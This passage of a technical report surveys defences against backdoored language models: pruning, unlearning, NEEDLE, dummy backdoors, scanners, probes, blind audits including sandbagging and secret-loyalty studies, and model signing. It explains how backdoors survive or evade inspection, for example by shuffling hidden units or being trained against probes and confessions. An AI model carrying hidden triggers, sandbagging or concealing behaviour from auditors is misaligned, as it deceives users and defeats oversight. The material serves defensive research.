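Pruning removes parts of a network by setting their weights to zero. *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models* (2024) explains that defenders usually prune neurons, the small units in a layer, that hardly respond to clean inputs, because these may belong to a backdoor. Defenders can find such neurons using clean text, without knowing the trigger. But if a backdoor shares its neurons with ordinary skills, pruning will either miss it or remove those skills too.

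Cruder pruning, which removes the smallest weights, does little. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) tested it on a backdoor that made Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests. Deleting the smaller half of the weights in the poisoned LoRA adapter reduced attack success only from 84% to 75%. Rounding the model's weights to 4-bit precision left it at 83%.

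More selective pruning has done much better. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) first search for words that act like triggers, then remove the neurons most closely tied to the response. The search doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because they found that fragments of a trigger could also set off the payload. Across six models, the method cut the attack success rate by more than 95%, so a rate of 70% would fall below 3.5%. It altered 0.1% of the neurons, and the models kept an average of 97% of their normal performance. Because the search starts from harmful requests, it may miss a payload unrelated to them.

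### Unlearning

Unlearning tries to make a trained model behave as if certain examples had never been in its training data. Retraining without those examples achieves this exactly, and approximate methods aim for a similar result with less compute. The defender needs the poisoned examples, but someone who has only downloaded a model seldom has them.

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods on poisoned image classifiers and language models. They gave the methods every poisoned example and a fairly large amount of computation, but none could undo all the types of poisoning tested. They concluded that the methods offered limited benefit over retraining. *MUBox* (2025) also found that the success of unlearning varied considerably with the type and setting of the attack.

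A developer may find only some of the poison. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) presents a method for this situation that reduced the average loss of accuracy to 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for an earlier method.

### Retraining or editing with a known trigger

A defender who knows the trigger can put it into ordinary prompts and train the model to answer them normally. This targeted retraining pushes the weights behind the trigger to change, which training on clean examples may not do. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) compares it with the paper's own method, NEEDLE, and three others on two models with 4 billion parameters. The table gives averages over six backdoors, which succeeded in about 99% of triggered trials before any treatment. Changes in normal performance are relative to the backdoored model.

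| Method | Needs the trigger? | Attack success afterwards, Gemma | Attack success afterwards, Qwen | Change in normal performance, Gemma and Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on clean examples | No | 69.3% | 65.4% | +0.8% and +2.0% |
| Retraining with the trigger and normal answers | Yes | 29.4% | 29.6% | +0.7% and +1.9% |
| CROW | No | 5.0% | 63.3% | −14.8% and −4.5% |
| BD-VAX | No | 37.6% | 27.8% | +1.6% and +3.9% |
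| NEEDLE | Yes | 1.7% | 5.0% | −0.5% and −0.7% |

CROW fine-tunes a model so that its activations change direction less from one layer to the next. BD-VAX creates its own backdoored variants, compares their weights with those of clean variants to find suspicious components, and suppresses those components before further fine-tuning. The averages don't show how much results differed between attacks. Retraining with the trigger removed some backdoors almost completely but left others nearly intact.

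NEEDLE edits the weights without any training. Its principle follows from the hand-made edit W + uvᵀ described earlier, which makes a layer add u to its output when the trigger appears. Let b be u scaled to length 1, and let I be the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged. Multiplying the layer's weights by I − bbᵀ removes everything the layer writes in the direction of b:

(I − bbᵀ)(W + uvᵀ) = W − bbᵀW.

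The edit removes the attacker's term, but it also removes bbᵀW, the part of the layer's ordinary output that pointed in the same direction. In a real model, the defender has to estimate b by comparing average activations with and without the trigger, so the method requires the trigger. NEEDLE repeats the edit in layers 12 to 34.

Kim and colleagues found that the backdoor's direction overlapped with the directions a model uses to refuse harmful requests. When they removed the backdoor's direction alone from Gemma in one test, the rate of harmful responses rose by 14 percentage points. NEEDLE therefore preserves four refusal directions, which reduced the rise to about 6 points. NEEDLE eliminated a backdoor that inserted a secret key into program code, but was less effective when the payload was a refusal. In the worst such case, the attack still worked in 15.5% of trials.

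### Removing a backdoor with an unknown trigger

Iwahana and colleagues found a way to remove a backdoor without the real trigger. The defender trains a second, "dummy" backdoor into the model, with the same kind of payload but a trigger the defender chooses, then trains the model to answer normally when that trigger appears. This can remove the attacker's backdoor too, because different triggers with the same payload change a model's activations in similar ways.

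Each step used 200 examples. The attacker's trigger was a rare string, a Shakespearean writing style or an unusual sentence structure. On Llama 3.1 8B, the three attack success rates fell from 84%, 93% and 78% to 1%, 7% and 2%. MT-Bench scores rose slightly for Llama but fell from about 4.6 to 4.1 out of 10 for Mistral.

The defender has to know or guess what the payload does. A dummy backdoor that produced insults did not reliably remove one that made the model comply with harmful requests. Iwahana and colleagues didn't test the method against backdoors designed to avoid it.

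*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier et al., 2026) reports similar spillover between payloads of different kinds. The researchers planted up to eight backdoors in each of six models, then trained each model to ignore one trigger at a time. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French. Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence stayed almost fully effective when the researchers removed other kinds. Every trigger was three unusual words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore that pattern.

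### Has the backdoor really gone?

An attack success rate near zero shows that the known trigger no longer works. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) argues that parts of the backdoor may remain, and proposes a test that fine-tunes the cleaned model to try to bring the backdoor back. The paper also describes an attack that reactivates backdoors just by querying the cleaned model.

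Many defences do badly on such tests. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports that training on as few as 50 poisoned examples restored a high attack success rate in models cleaned by pruning. Those examples might have planted a new backdoor, but the rate rose much more slowly in models cleaned by the paper's own method, which removes directions much as NEEDLE does. This suggests that pruning had left some of the original backdoor in place. In tests on image models, *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found that most of the defences it compared offered only "superficial safety".

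Reactivation matters most for models that other people will fine-tune on data they haven't checked. A company that controls all later training gives an attacker fewer opportunities.

The accuracy losses reported for these methods can also be misleading. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) ran eight defences on image classifiers that had never had a working backdoor. Seven reduced accuracy, by between 0.13 and 5.70 percentage points, and the eighth ruined the models. Some of the reported loss is therefore damage the defence would do to any model. Xu and colleagues also traced apparent gains from fine-tuning to a training schedule that had left some poisoned models with unusually low starting accuracy. The small gains in the table above may have a similar cause, though none of *TARE*'s claims are based on language models.

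### Where a patch does help

Some backdoors fade under clean training, as ordinary rare-word triggers did in two of the three models in the P-Trojan experiments. When Iwahana and colleagues simply fine-tuned Llama on refusals of harmful requests, the backdoor triggered by sentence structure fell from 78% to 24%, but the one triggered by Shakespearean style fell only from 93% to 88%.

Published tests may underestimate how well clean training removes backdoors when they use little data. *BackdoorLLM* (2024), a benchmark that several later experiments build on, uses only 100 clean examples for this defence. However, Bouger and colleagues trained their models on about 84 million tokens of clean text as a control, and the backdoors in their main Llama model remained fully effective. A developer can't tell in advance whether clean training will remove a backdoor.

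Replacing a poisoned chat template with a trusted one removes the payload completely from that installation, without changing the weights. Anyone who downloads the original package again gets the malicious template back, so the publisher still has to correct the file.

Blocking a network connection can stop a payload that depends on one, such as Keenadu or the fake Privacy Filter. If an agent's machine can contact only approved addresses, a backdoor in the agent can't send private data to an outside server. The protection lasts until the attacker finds another route or somebody runs the artefact on an unprotected network. It doesn't stop a payload that works locally, such as one that writes insecure code.

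### The order of an effective recall

These measures buy time for a recall, in which the publisher withdraws the artefact and everything built from it. The order of the steps matters:

1. **Stop distribution.** The publisher removes the artefact from download sites, update servers and build systems, and keeps an isolated copy for investigators. This prevents new copies and new descendants.
2. **Trace descendants.** The publisher lists every known artefact built from the infected one, then everything built from those. The list should include student models and any models trained on data the infected model produced.
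3. **Revoke trust.** Operators configure their machines to reject the listed artefacts, even those with valid signatures, such as SolarWinds' infected updates.
4. **Rebuild from a clean ancestor.** Developers return to the last artefact from before the payload entered and repeat the later steps with verified inputs. Each descendant needs its own rebuild.
5. **Replace the copies.** Operators shut down the old copies and start new ones from the rebuilt artefact.

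If an operator replaces the running copies before rebuilding the artefact, the new copies will start from the same infected artefact. Waiting for ordinary turnover after the rebuild is risky, since at 10% a day about 42 of the 1,000 servers would still be infected a month later. If the payload is already doing damage, the operator should disconnect the copies at once and carry out the recall while they are offline. A recall can't recover stolen passwords or data, so users may have to change their passwords and access keys.

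### When the ancestor is a large model

Rebuilding ordinary software may take minutes or hours. For a model, the work required depends mainly on when the payload entered. If it entered during fine-tuning, the base model is clean and the developer can repeat just the fine-tuning. If it entered during pretraining, the only clean version to rebuild from may be the untrained network.

A common estimate puts training at about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, for a model that uses all its weights on every token. For 520 billion parameters and 11 trillion tokens, the figures Vassilev and colleagues cite, this comes to

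6 × (5.2 × 10¹¹) × (1.1 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations.

Suppose a company has 10,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second. The training run would take about 99 days and, at an assumed $2 per chip-hour, cost about $48 million. Fine-tuning the same model on 100 million tokens would take 1/110,000 as much computation and cost a few hundred dollars. These figures exclude the cost of staff, testing, failed runs and the service the company can't offer in the meantime.

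Saved checkpoints from earlier in pretraining may not help much. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random through the data, the first one appears on average after only 0.4% of training, so going back to a checkpoint from before it means repeating nearly all of the training. Given that expense, a company might reasonably choose to edit the weights and restrict the model's use while it decides whether to retrain.

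Retraining also fails if poisoned examples remain undetected in the data. Schoepf and Foster point out that these examples will plant the trigger again in the new model. If an attacker placed 2,500 poisoned documents in the training data and the developer's filter found 90% of them, 250 would remain. That is as many as Souly and colleagues needed to make models of up to 13 billion parameters write gibberish.

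## Can inspection find a payload before the artefact is used?

A recall can begin only after somebody has noticed the payload, so finding one before anyone runs the artefact would be far better. Altered chat templates and extra bytes are easy to check for, but a payload in the weights is hard to find.

The simplest inspection is to try inputs and see whether the model misbehaves. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000ⁿ sequences of n tokens. The table shows how long it would take to try them all at a million tests a second, far faster than any inspector could run a large model.

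| Length of trigger | Possible triggers | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 100,000 | 0.1 seconds |
| 2 tokens | 10¹⁰ | 2.8 hours |
| 3 tokens | 10¹⁵ | 32 years |
| 4 tokens | 10²⁰ | 3.2 million years |
| 5 tokens | 10²⁵ | 320 billion years |

A test suite of a million prompts would cover only one in a hundred trillion possible four-token triggers. The inspector would also have to recognise the payload when it appeared. The trigger may also be a writing style, a topic or the length of the input rather than a fixed sequence.

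Real backdoors often respond to inexact versions of the trigger, so this count can overstate the search needed. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, the paper behind Microsoft's scanner research, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested random selections of tokens from a five-token trigger. In their smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the payload about half the time. Larger models varied, and some needed most of the trigger. If one token is enough, the search shrinks from 10²⁵ possibilities to 100,000. However, an attacker could train the model to ignore partial triggers.

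Inspectors therefore try to use more than the model's answers to ordinary questions. The main methods differ in what the inspector looks for and what the inspector needs to do the search.

| Method | What the inspector looks for | What the inspector needs |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger reconstruction | An input that sets off the payload | The weights |
| Trained classifier | Statistical differences between clean and backdoored models | The weights, and many example models of both kinds |
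| Comparison with the base model | Suspicious changes made by fine-tuning | Both models, usually with their weights |
| Activation probe | Internal signs that a payload is active | The model's activations and, in most versions, triggered examples |
| Blind audit | Any hidden behaviour | At least the ability to send messages |

### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse, published in 2019, is an early method for image classifiers. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US government research programme, explain that it works out a possible trigger for each category and then compares them. For a category t, the inspector searches for a pattern Δ and a mask m that give the lowest value of

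average of ℓ(f((1 − m)x + mΔ), t) + λ × (size of m).

The mask sets how much of each pixel the pattern replaces. The first term is low when the classifier puts all the patched images in category t, the second is low when the patch is small, and λ balances the two. It usually takes a large patch to make a clean classifier label every photograph as a speed limit sign. If the classifier has a backdoor, a patch the size of a sticker may be enough, so one category needs a much smaller patch than the others.

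The test assumes that the trigger is small, that the payload always makes the model output the same category, and that the backdoor is already active. BadBone's models passed because their backdoor wasn't active yet.

The search is harder in a language model than in an image classifier. An inspector can change a pixel slightly and see whether the result improves, but can only swap one token for another. The payload can also be any text, so there is no short list of categories to check.

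Bullwinkel and colleagues avoid most of the search by getting the model to reveal its own poisoned training examples. Language models memorise some of their training data, and the researchers found that backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. Their scanner has four steps:

1. It gives the model only the chat-template markers that come before a user's message, then collects what the model writes under 510 different sampling settings.
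2. It looks for strings of characters that keep recurring in this text.
3. It puts each candidate string in front of a few ordinary questions and scores the model's reaction.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers.

The score for a candidate x is an average over the questions of

L(x) = γ × L_attn + δ × L_ent + ζ × L_div,

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weightings and a low score is suspicious. L_attn measures how strongly the candidate influences the model's processing of the question. It is low for a real trigger, because a backdoored model handles the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. L_ent is low when the model becomes unusually certain of its next words, as it does when the payload is a fixed phrase. L_div is low when the model's normal answer has become improbable.

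The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them the payload was a fixed hostile phrase, and the scanner caught 36. In the other six it was insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next, and the scanner caught five. It flagged none of 13 clean models and did better than two earlier methods, BAIT and ICLScan.

These are good results, but the backdoors suited the method. All came from supervised fine-tuning and used a fixed sequence of tokens as the trigger. The last step also used a different check for each payload, one for repeated phrases and one for insecure code. An inspector who doesn't know the payload might not have the right check. Microsoft adds that the scanner needs the model's files, so it can't examine a model available only through an online service. The company recommends using the scanner as one part of a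 wider defence.

A trigger defined by its meaning is harder to recover, because many different sentences can express that meaning and there may be no recurring string to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor that responds when a user seems obsessed with a certain series of novels. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have triggered it. This wasn't a full test of Microsoft's scanner, because the researchers used a single sampling setting.

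Qin, Hua and colleagues made the task easier by assuming that the inspector already knows the payload and only has to find the trigger. They could work out triggers in toy models but not in more realistic ones. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to output its own trigger.

### TrojAI: learning from examples of backdoored models

An inspector can also train a classifier on many clean and backdoored models to tell them apart. TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence community's research agency IARPA, began large-scale tests of this method and of trigger reconstruction in 2020. In each round, competing teams developed detectors using example models, and evaluators ran the detectors on models the teams had never seen. The models' tasks ranged from recognising images to spotting malicious PDF files, and later rounds included language models.

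The classifiers worked from statistics of the weights, so they were fast and needed no test inputs. Reese and colleagues report that the classifiers did best on small models, when the teams had similar models to learn from. In large models, the traces of a backdoor were too faint to detect. Trigger reconstruction took much more computation but was arguably the most successful method, especially as the models grew.

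The programme measured detectors partly by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a backdoored model a higher score than a clean one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, while guessing gives 0.5. In a 2024 round with language models, the best detectors from four teams each scored 1. But every backdoor in that round worked in more than 95% of triggered trials, and an attacker who can keep trying may be content with a less reliable one. When the evaluators ran the same four detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. In an earlier round with question-answering models, though, less reliable backdoors lowered the typical detector's AUC by less than 0.05.

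Ordinary training can also teach a clean model a false shortcut, such as linking cows with grass, and a detector may mistake the shortcut for a backdoor. In nine of the first 12 rounds, between 4% and 14% of the clean models were wrongly flagged by at least half of the teams. In one round, half of these models had been trained on the same dataset, one of 11 in use. The evaluators couldn't establish whether the dataset had created real weaknesses in the models or had only caused errors in the detectors.

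Detectors also tended to learn the peculiarities of one round, and changes in the learning rate or the length of training could make them less reliable. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than using one team's. Even so, the final report calls large language models an unsolved security challenge, and it lists models with more than seven billion parameters among the gaps in the programme's work.

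### Comparing a model with its base

Fine-tuning usually changes a model only slightly, so an inspector who also has the base model can subtract its weights and study the difference. *Watch the Weights* (2025), the method that produced so many false alarms in Boisvert and colleagues' tests, was less reliable without the base model. Using weight differences, it detected the backdoors perfectly in five models. Using only the fine-tuned weights, it still did so in two of them, but in the other three it flagged only about 7%, 43% and 45% of triggered outputs. It also flagged roughly 10% of ordinary inputs.

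Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, translate the weight difference from fine-tuning into a ranked list of tokens. In 11 of 12 settings, the top ten tokens from their best method included one that named the backdoor.

They also show how an attacker can evade each kind of comparison. Some methods compare the two models' outputs or activations. An attacker can defeat these by penalising the model during fine-tuning whenever it gives the backdoor's words any probability on clean inputs. This doesn't affect comparisons of weights, but an attacker can defeat those by shuffling the model's hidden units. Take a block with two weight matrices, W₁ and W₂, and a function σ that acts on each number separately. If P is a matrix that puts the hidden units in a different order, then

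(W₂Pᵀ) σ(PW₁x) = W₂ σ(W₁x).

The shuffled block gives exactly the same output, but its weights are in different places, so subtracting the base model's weights produces mostly noise. Comparing outputs and activations still works. If an inspector uses both kinds of comparison, the attacker has to evade both, and could try to do so by combining the two tricks. The inspector might also undo the shuffle by matching each unit with its counterpart in the base model.

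If the payload was already in the base model, subtraction removes it from view.

### Probing a model's activations

A probe is a small classifier that works on a model's activations. In a simple version, μ₁ is the average of the activations for triggered inputs and μ₀ is the average for ordinary ones. An input with activations h gets the score

(μ₁ − μ₀) · h,

and the probe raises an alarm if the score is above a chosen threshold.

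TrojAI's evaluators tested such probes on backdoored language models, training one after every layer. The best AUC for each backdoor had a median of 0.993 and a mean of 0.935. To check that the probes weren't just recognising an unusual word, the evaluators also put the last word of the trigger into the clean texts, and the best results hardly changed. Performance mostly levelled off after the fourth of 32 layers, so an active backdoor can be detected early in the model's processing. The average best AUC was 0.998 when the training examples had placed the payload immediately after the trigger, but fell to 0.865 when they had placed it at a random distance after the trigger.

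An inspector seldom has examples containing the trigger to train a probe on. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes probes for sleeper agents that reached an AUC above 0.99 even when trained on general pairs of contrasting statements without the trigger. It warns that an attacker who knows the probe could train a backdoor to evade it, and that the result may not hold for other model families.

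Even a perfect probe can detect a backdoor only when an input activates it. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider probes unrealistic for checking an unknown model, because the inspector has no prompts that trigger the payload. Probes are better suited to monitoring a model in use.

An internal feature that reveals a trigger may not control the payload. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters in which a trigger switched the output from English to French or German. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the language switch. Suppressing certain other features stopped the switch.

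### Blind audits

In a blind audit, investigators examine a model without knowing what is wrong with it. For *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Anthropic and its fellowship programme built 56 models to be audited this way. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or inventing citations, and was given further training to stop it admitting the behaviour. The main models had 70 billion parameters.

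The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model at length and then made ten guesses. The researchers counted an audit as successful if any guess was right, and ran 16 audits on each model with each set of tools. The table gives some of the results.

| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
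| Changing the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Many varied reply openings for the model to continue | 51.6% |
| Many varied prompts for the model to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many varied texts to complete, without the chat format | 58.0% |

In the three most successful set-ups, a second model wrote the varied inputs. Tools that examined the model's activations did less well overall, though some had produced useful evidence when the researchers tested them separately. The agent sometimes underused these tools or couldn't pick out the relevant evidence.

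The training method made a large difference. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of audits when the model had learned its behaviour from documents describing it, but most of the advantage disappeared when the model had learned from example conversations and had been trained more strongly not to confess.

Many of these behaviours turn up in ordinary conversation, so a backdoor with a rare trigger would probably be harder to find. Every model tested also had one of the behaviours, so the test doesn't show how often the agent would wrongly flag a clean model. Secret loyalties may be even harder to find. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that audits based on the models' answers found nothing until the auditors knew who the loyalty was to.

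Human investigators have also done blind audits. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team examined ten models for sandbagging, deliberately doing badly on tests. The paper gives no detection rate, because ten models are too few and a team that knows the answers can't repeat the audit blind. The team tried several promising methods only after learning the answers. The paper still rates people above automated agents at this work.

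### Backdoors that no efficient inspector can find

All these methods might improve, but inspection has a mathematical limit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that an attacker can build backdoors that no efficient inspector can detect. An inspector is efficient if its computing time grows moderately as the attacker's secret key gets longer, which rules out trying every key.

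Their first result covers any classifier, but only if the inspector can't look inside it. It uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can create but anyone with the matching public key can check. Starting from a clean classifier h, the attacker makes a classifier h′ that follows the rule

- h′(x) = the attacker's choice, if x contains a valid signature;
- h′(x) = h(x), if it does not.

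The attacker can hide a signature in small changes to the input. An inspector who can only submit inputs would have to forge a signature to find an input on which h′ and h differ. The proof assumes that forgery is infeasible, and much of internet security depends on the same assumption. At a common security level, guessing a signature would take around 2¹²⁸ (3 × 10³⁸) attempts.

An inspector with the model's files might notice the part that checks signatures. The second result therefore deals with an inspector who has the complete model and its training data, but it covers only a few simple types of model. One type starts by drawing random vectors ωᵢ and random numbers bᵢ, and turns each input into the features

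cos(2π(ωᵢ · x + bᵢ)).

Training then sets only the weight of each feature in the sum. A dishonest trainer uses the right data and training method but tampers with the random choice of vectors. In simplified form, the trainer picks the vectors ωᵢ so that, for some secret vector s, every ωᵢ · s is close to a whole number plus a half. Because cos(2π(z + ½)) = −cos(2πz), adding s to an input reverses the sign of nearly every feature and so reverses the model's yes-or-no answer.

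The security of this backdoor depends on a problem called continuous learning with errors. If the problem is as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient test can distinguish the trainer's vectors from ordinary random ones.

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that under standard assumptions "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible", so no efficient inspector can catch every possible backdoor. Real backdoors aren't necessarily undetectable, though, and Microsoft's scanner found most of the ordinary ones it was tested on. Their second proof doesn't cover today's language models, whose training adjusts many layers of weights.

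Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that some attackers can't achieve this kind of protection. Suppose the attacker influences training only through the labels of poisoned examples. The model then has to learn from those examples which inputs are triggers. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same training and learn the same rule, so the attacker can't plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

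Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one version, whether a list was a trigger depended on the number at one secret position. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models applied the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models reconstructed it with 85% to 93% accuracy. In the other version, the rule combined all 16 numbers with a secret key. The accuracy of both the attacker's and the defender's models stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing, although the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples.

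The argument doesn't apply to an attacker who edits the weights directly. Kaneko cites work in which Draguns and others built cryptographic functions into a language model's weights this way. The argument also requires the defender to have a representative set of triggered inputs. An inspector usually lacks these before anyone has used the model, so finding the first triggers may still be very hard, even though poisoned labels can't create a cryptographic barrier.

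### Five bad files among three million

A scanner can be very accurate and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Imagine one that catches 99% of payloads and wrongly flags 1% of clean files. A public hub runs it on 3,273,389 files, of which five are malicious, the same numbers as in the Malspark scan. The expected numbers of alarms are

- true alarms: 0.99 × 5 ≈ 5;
- false alarms: 0.01 × 3,273,384 ≈ 32,700.

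Only about one alarm in 6,600 is correct. If each alarm takes an hour to investigate, the false ones will occupy one person for about 16 years. For half of the alarms to be correct, the scanner could wrongly flag no more than about one clean file in 660,000. To show with 95% confidence that it was this accurate, its makers would have to run it on about two million clean models without a false alarm. Microsoft's result of no false alarms on 13 clean models is encouraging, but a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would produce the same result about one time in 18.

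If the hub ran a second test on the flagged files, about 330 false alarms would remain, and a third test would leave about three, provided each test was as accurate as the scanner and made independent mistakes. But the mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because TrojAI found that some clean models misled detectors from several teams. It would be more practical to check every file for things a program can identify with few mistakes, such as extra bytes or dangerous function calls, and to scan the weights of only the most popular models.

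A buyer who checks one model is in a better position. If the model is clean, there is a 1% chance of a false alarm, and the buyer can respond by testing further or choosing another model. What an alarm means depends on how likely a payload was beforehand. If p is that probability, the probability after an alarm is

0.99p / (0.99p + 0.01(1 − p)).

| Probability before the scan | Probability after an alarm | Probability after a clean result |
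|---|---|---|
| 5 in 3,273,389 | 0.015% | About 1 in 65 million |
| 1% | 50% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 92% | 0.11% |

An alarm that means little for a model picked at random from the hub is a serious warning if the buyer already had reason to suspect the model, for example because it was a copy of a famous model published by an unknown account.

The last column assumes that the scanner catches 99% of the payloads that worry the buyer. A scanner that is excellent at finding fixed phrases may catch almost no backdoors that depend on a conversation's topic.

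## What do signatures and provenance records prove?

A buyer who suspects a copy of a famous model can compare it with the original developer's published record, if there is one, instead of scanning its weights. Such records are evidence of *provenance*, meaning where an artefact came from, what went into it and who changed it. They can reveal a swapped file even when its payload is undetectable, because the check doesn't depend on how the file behaves.

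### From a hash to an attestation

The simplest record is a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, and changing a single weight in a model changes the result. An attacker would need about 2²⁵⁶ attempts to make a different file with the same hash. A user who downloads a model from an unofficial site can therefore compare its hash with the developer's to detect whether the file was replaced. But an attacker who controls the page that lists the hash can replace both the file and the hash.

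A digital signature prevents this. The developer signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An attacker without the private key can't sign a replacement file in the developer's name. However, an impostor can sign files with their own key. A valid signature on the fake Privacy Filter would have shown only that its uploader had signed it, so users have to know whose signature to expect.

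A transparency log is a public list that shows when somebody signed. It accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. The log combines the hashes of its entries in pairs, and repeats this with the results until one hash covers the whole list, so altering an old entry would change that final hash. Because 2³⁰ is about a billion, proving that one entry is in a log of a billion takes only about 30 hashes. A thief who steals a key in June can't create a signature with a log entry from March. The owner can watch the log for signatures they didn't make, but the thief's June signatures look valid until someone notices.

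An attestation is a signed statement about how an artefact was made. In simplified form, a build service with the private key K issues

A = sign_K(builder, steps, H(inputs), H(output)),

where H(…) stands for a hash. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), a SLSA provenance record covers the builder's identity, the build instructions, the parameters, the environment variables and the hashes of the dependencies. Someone who steals an upload password and builds a malicious version on a laptop can't get such a record from the project's build service. If the payload enters during the genuine build, though, the build service will issue a genuine attestation for it.

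### Sigstore and the SLSA levels

Developers used to keep signing keys for years, which gave thieves plenty of time to steal them. Sigstore, an open-source signing system, uses short-lived keys instead, so thieves can't steal a long-lived key from a disk. The signer logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties the account to a new key. The signature then goes into Rekor, Sigstore's public log. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that to verify a model, the user names the account they expect to have signed it and the company that runs the login. An attacker who takes over the signer's account can still sign models.

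The strength of an attestation depends on the service that issues it. SLSA's *Build* page sets out four levels:

| Level | Requirement | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | None |
| L1 | Provenance showing how the package was built | Mistakes and missing documentation |
| L2 | Signed provenance from a hosted build platform | Tampering after the build |
| L3 | A hardened build platform | Tampering during the build |

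At L3, the platform has to isolate builds from one another and keep its signing key away from the code it is building. SLSA version 1.2 has a separate Source Track, which covers how changes got into the source code, including whether anyone reviewed them.

### One model, from dataset to deployment

Different teams, and sometimes different companies, usually train a base model, fine-tune it and put it into an application, as Google (2025) points out. Imagine a company that fine-tunes an open-weight model on 20,000 of its own support conversations. A contractor then quantises the result, and the company runs it on its servers. A complete set of records might look like this:

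| Artefact | Who signs it | What the attestation contains | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | The company's data team | Source of the conversations, version of the filter, hash of the final dataset | That no conversation is poisoned |
| Base model | Its developer | Training code, hashes of the training data, settings, hash of the model | That the pretraining data was clean |
| Fine-tuned model | The company's training service | Hashes of the base model and dataset, settings, hash of the new model | That nobody had tampered with the training service |
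| Quantised model | The contractor | Hash of the fine-tuned model, conversion tool and settings, hash of the new file | That the contractor really used those settings |
| Server image | The company's build service | Hashes of the quantised model and the other software, hash of the image | That the assistant behaves safely |

The output hash in one attestation reappears as an input hash in the next, so an investigator can follow the chain back from a running server to the dataset. The transparency log would add a time for each signature.

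The company could use the OpenSSF Model Signing specification (OMS) for the signatures on models. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) developed it with industry partners, and *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented it in June 2025. The signing tool makes a manifest that lists every file in the package with its hash (Red Hat, *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*), and one signature covers the whole manifest. Signers can use Sigstore, a self-signed certificate or an ordinary key pair.

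A signed manifest protects only the files it lists. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) tested attacks through templates and metadata in a setting where developers signed only some files, such as the weights. The signature didn't cover the altered files, so it stayed valid. Signing the whole package and checking it before use would have prevented these attacks, but the paper found that this is rare on open model hubs.

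Quantisation creates another gap, because the developer's signature covers the original weights, not the smaller file that most people run at home. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face to see whether an outsider could repeat the quantisation from the published information and get an identical file. Under their rules, none qualified, because none recorded the compiler, processor type and related settings. Only 19 model cards (the repositories' description pages) named the version of the conversion tool.

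These details matter because two honest conversions of the same model can differ. In Liu and Tsai's tests, three of four quantisation formats produced different bytes on two types of computer, so a mismatch wouldn't prove tampering. The contractor's signature on the quantised file wouldn't rule out a backdoor either, because a dishonest contractor can validly sign a backdoored file.

The training stage has a similar gap. An attestation can list a dataset's hash, but the weights don't show that training used that dataset and nothing else. According to *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025), current methods can't efficiently bind evidence about training data to the models trained on it.

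### Bills of materials

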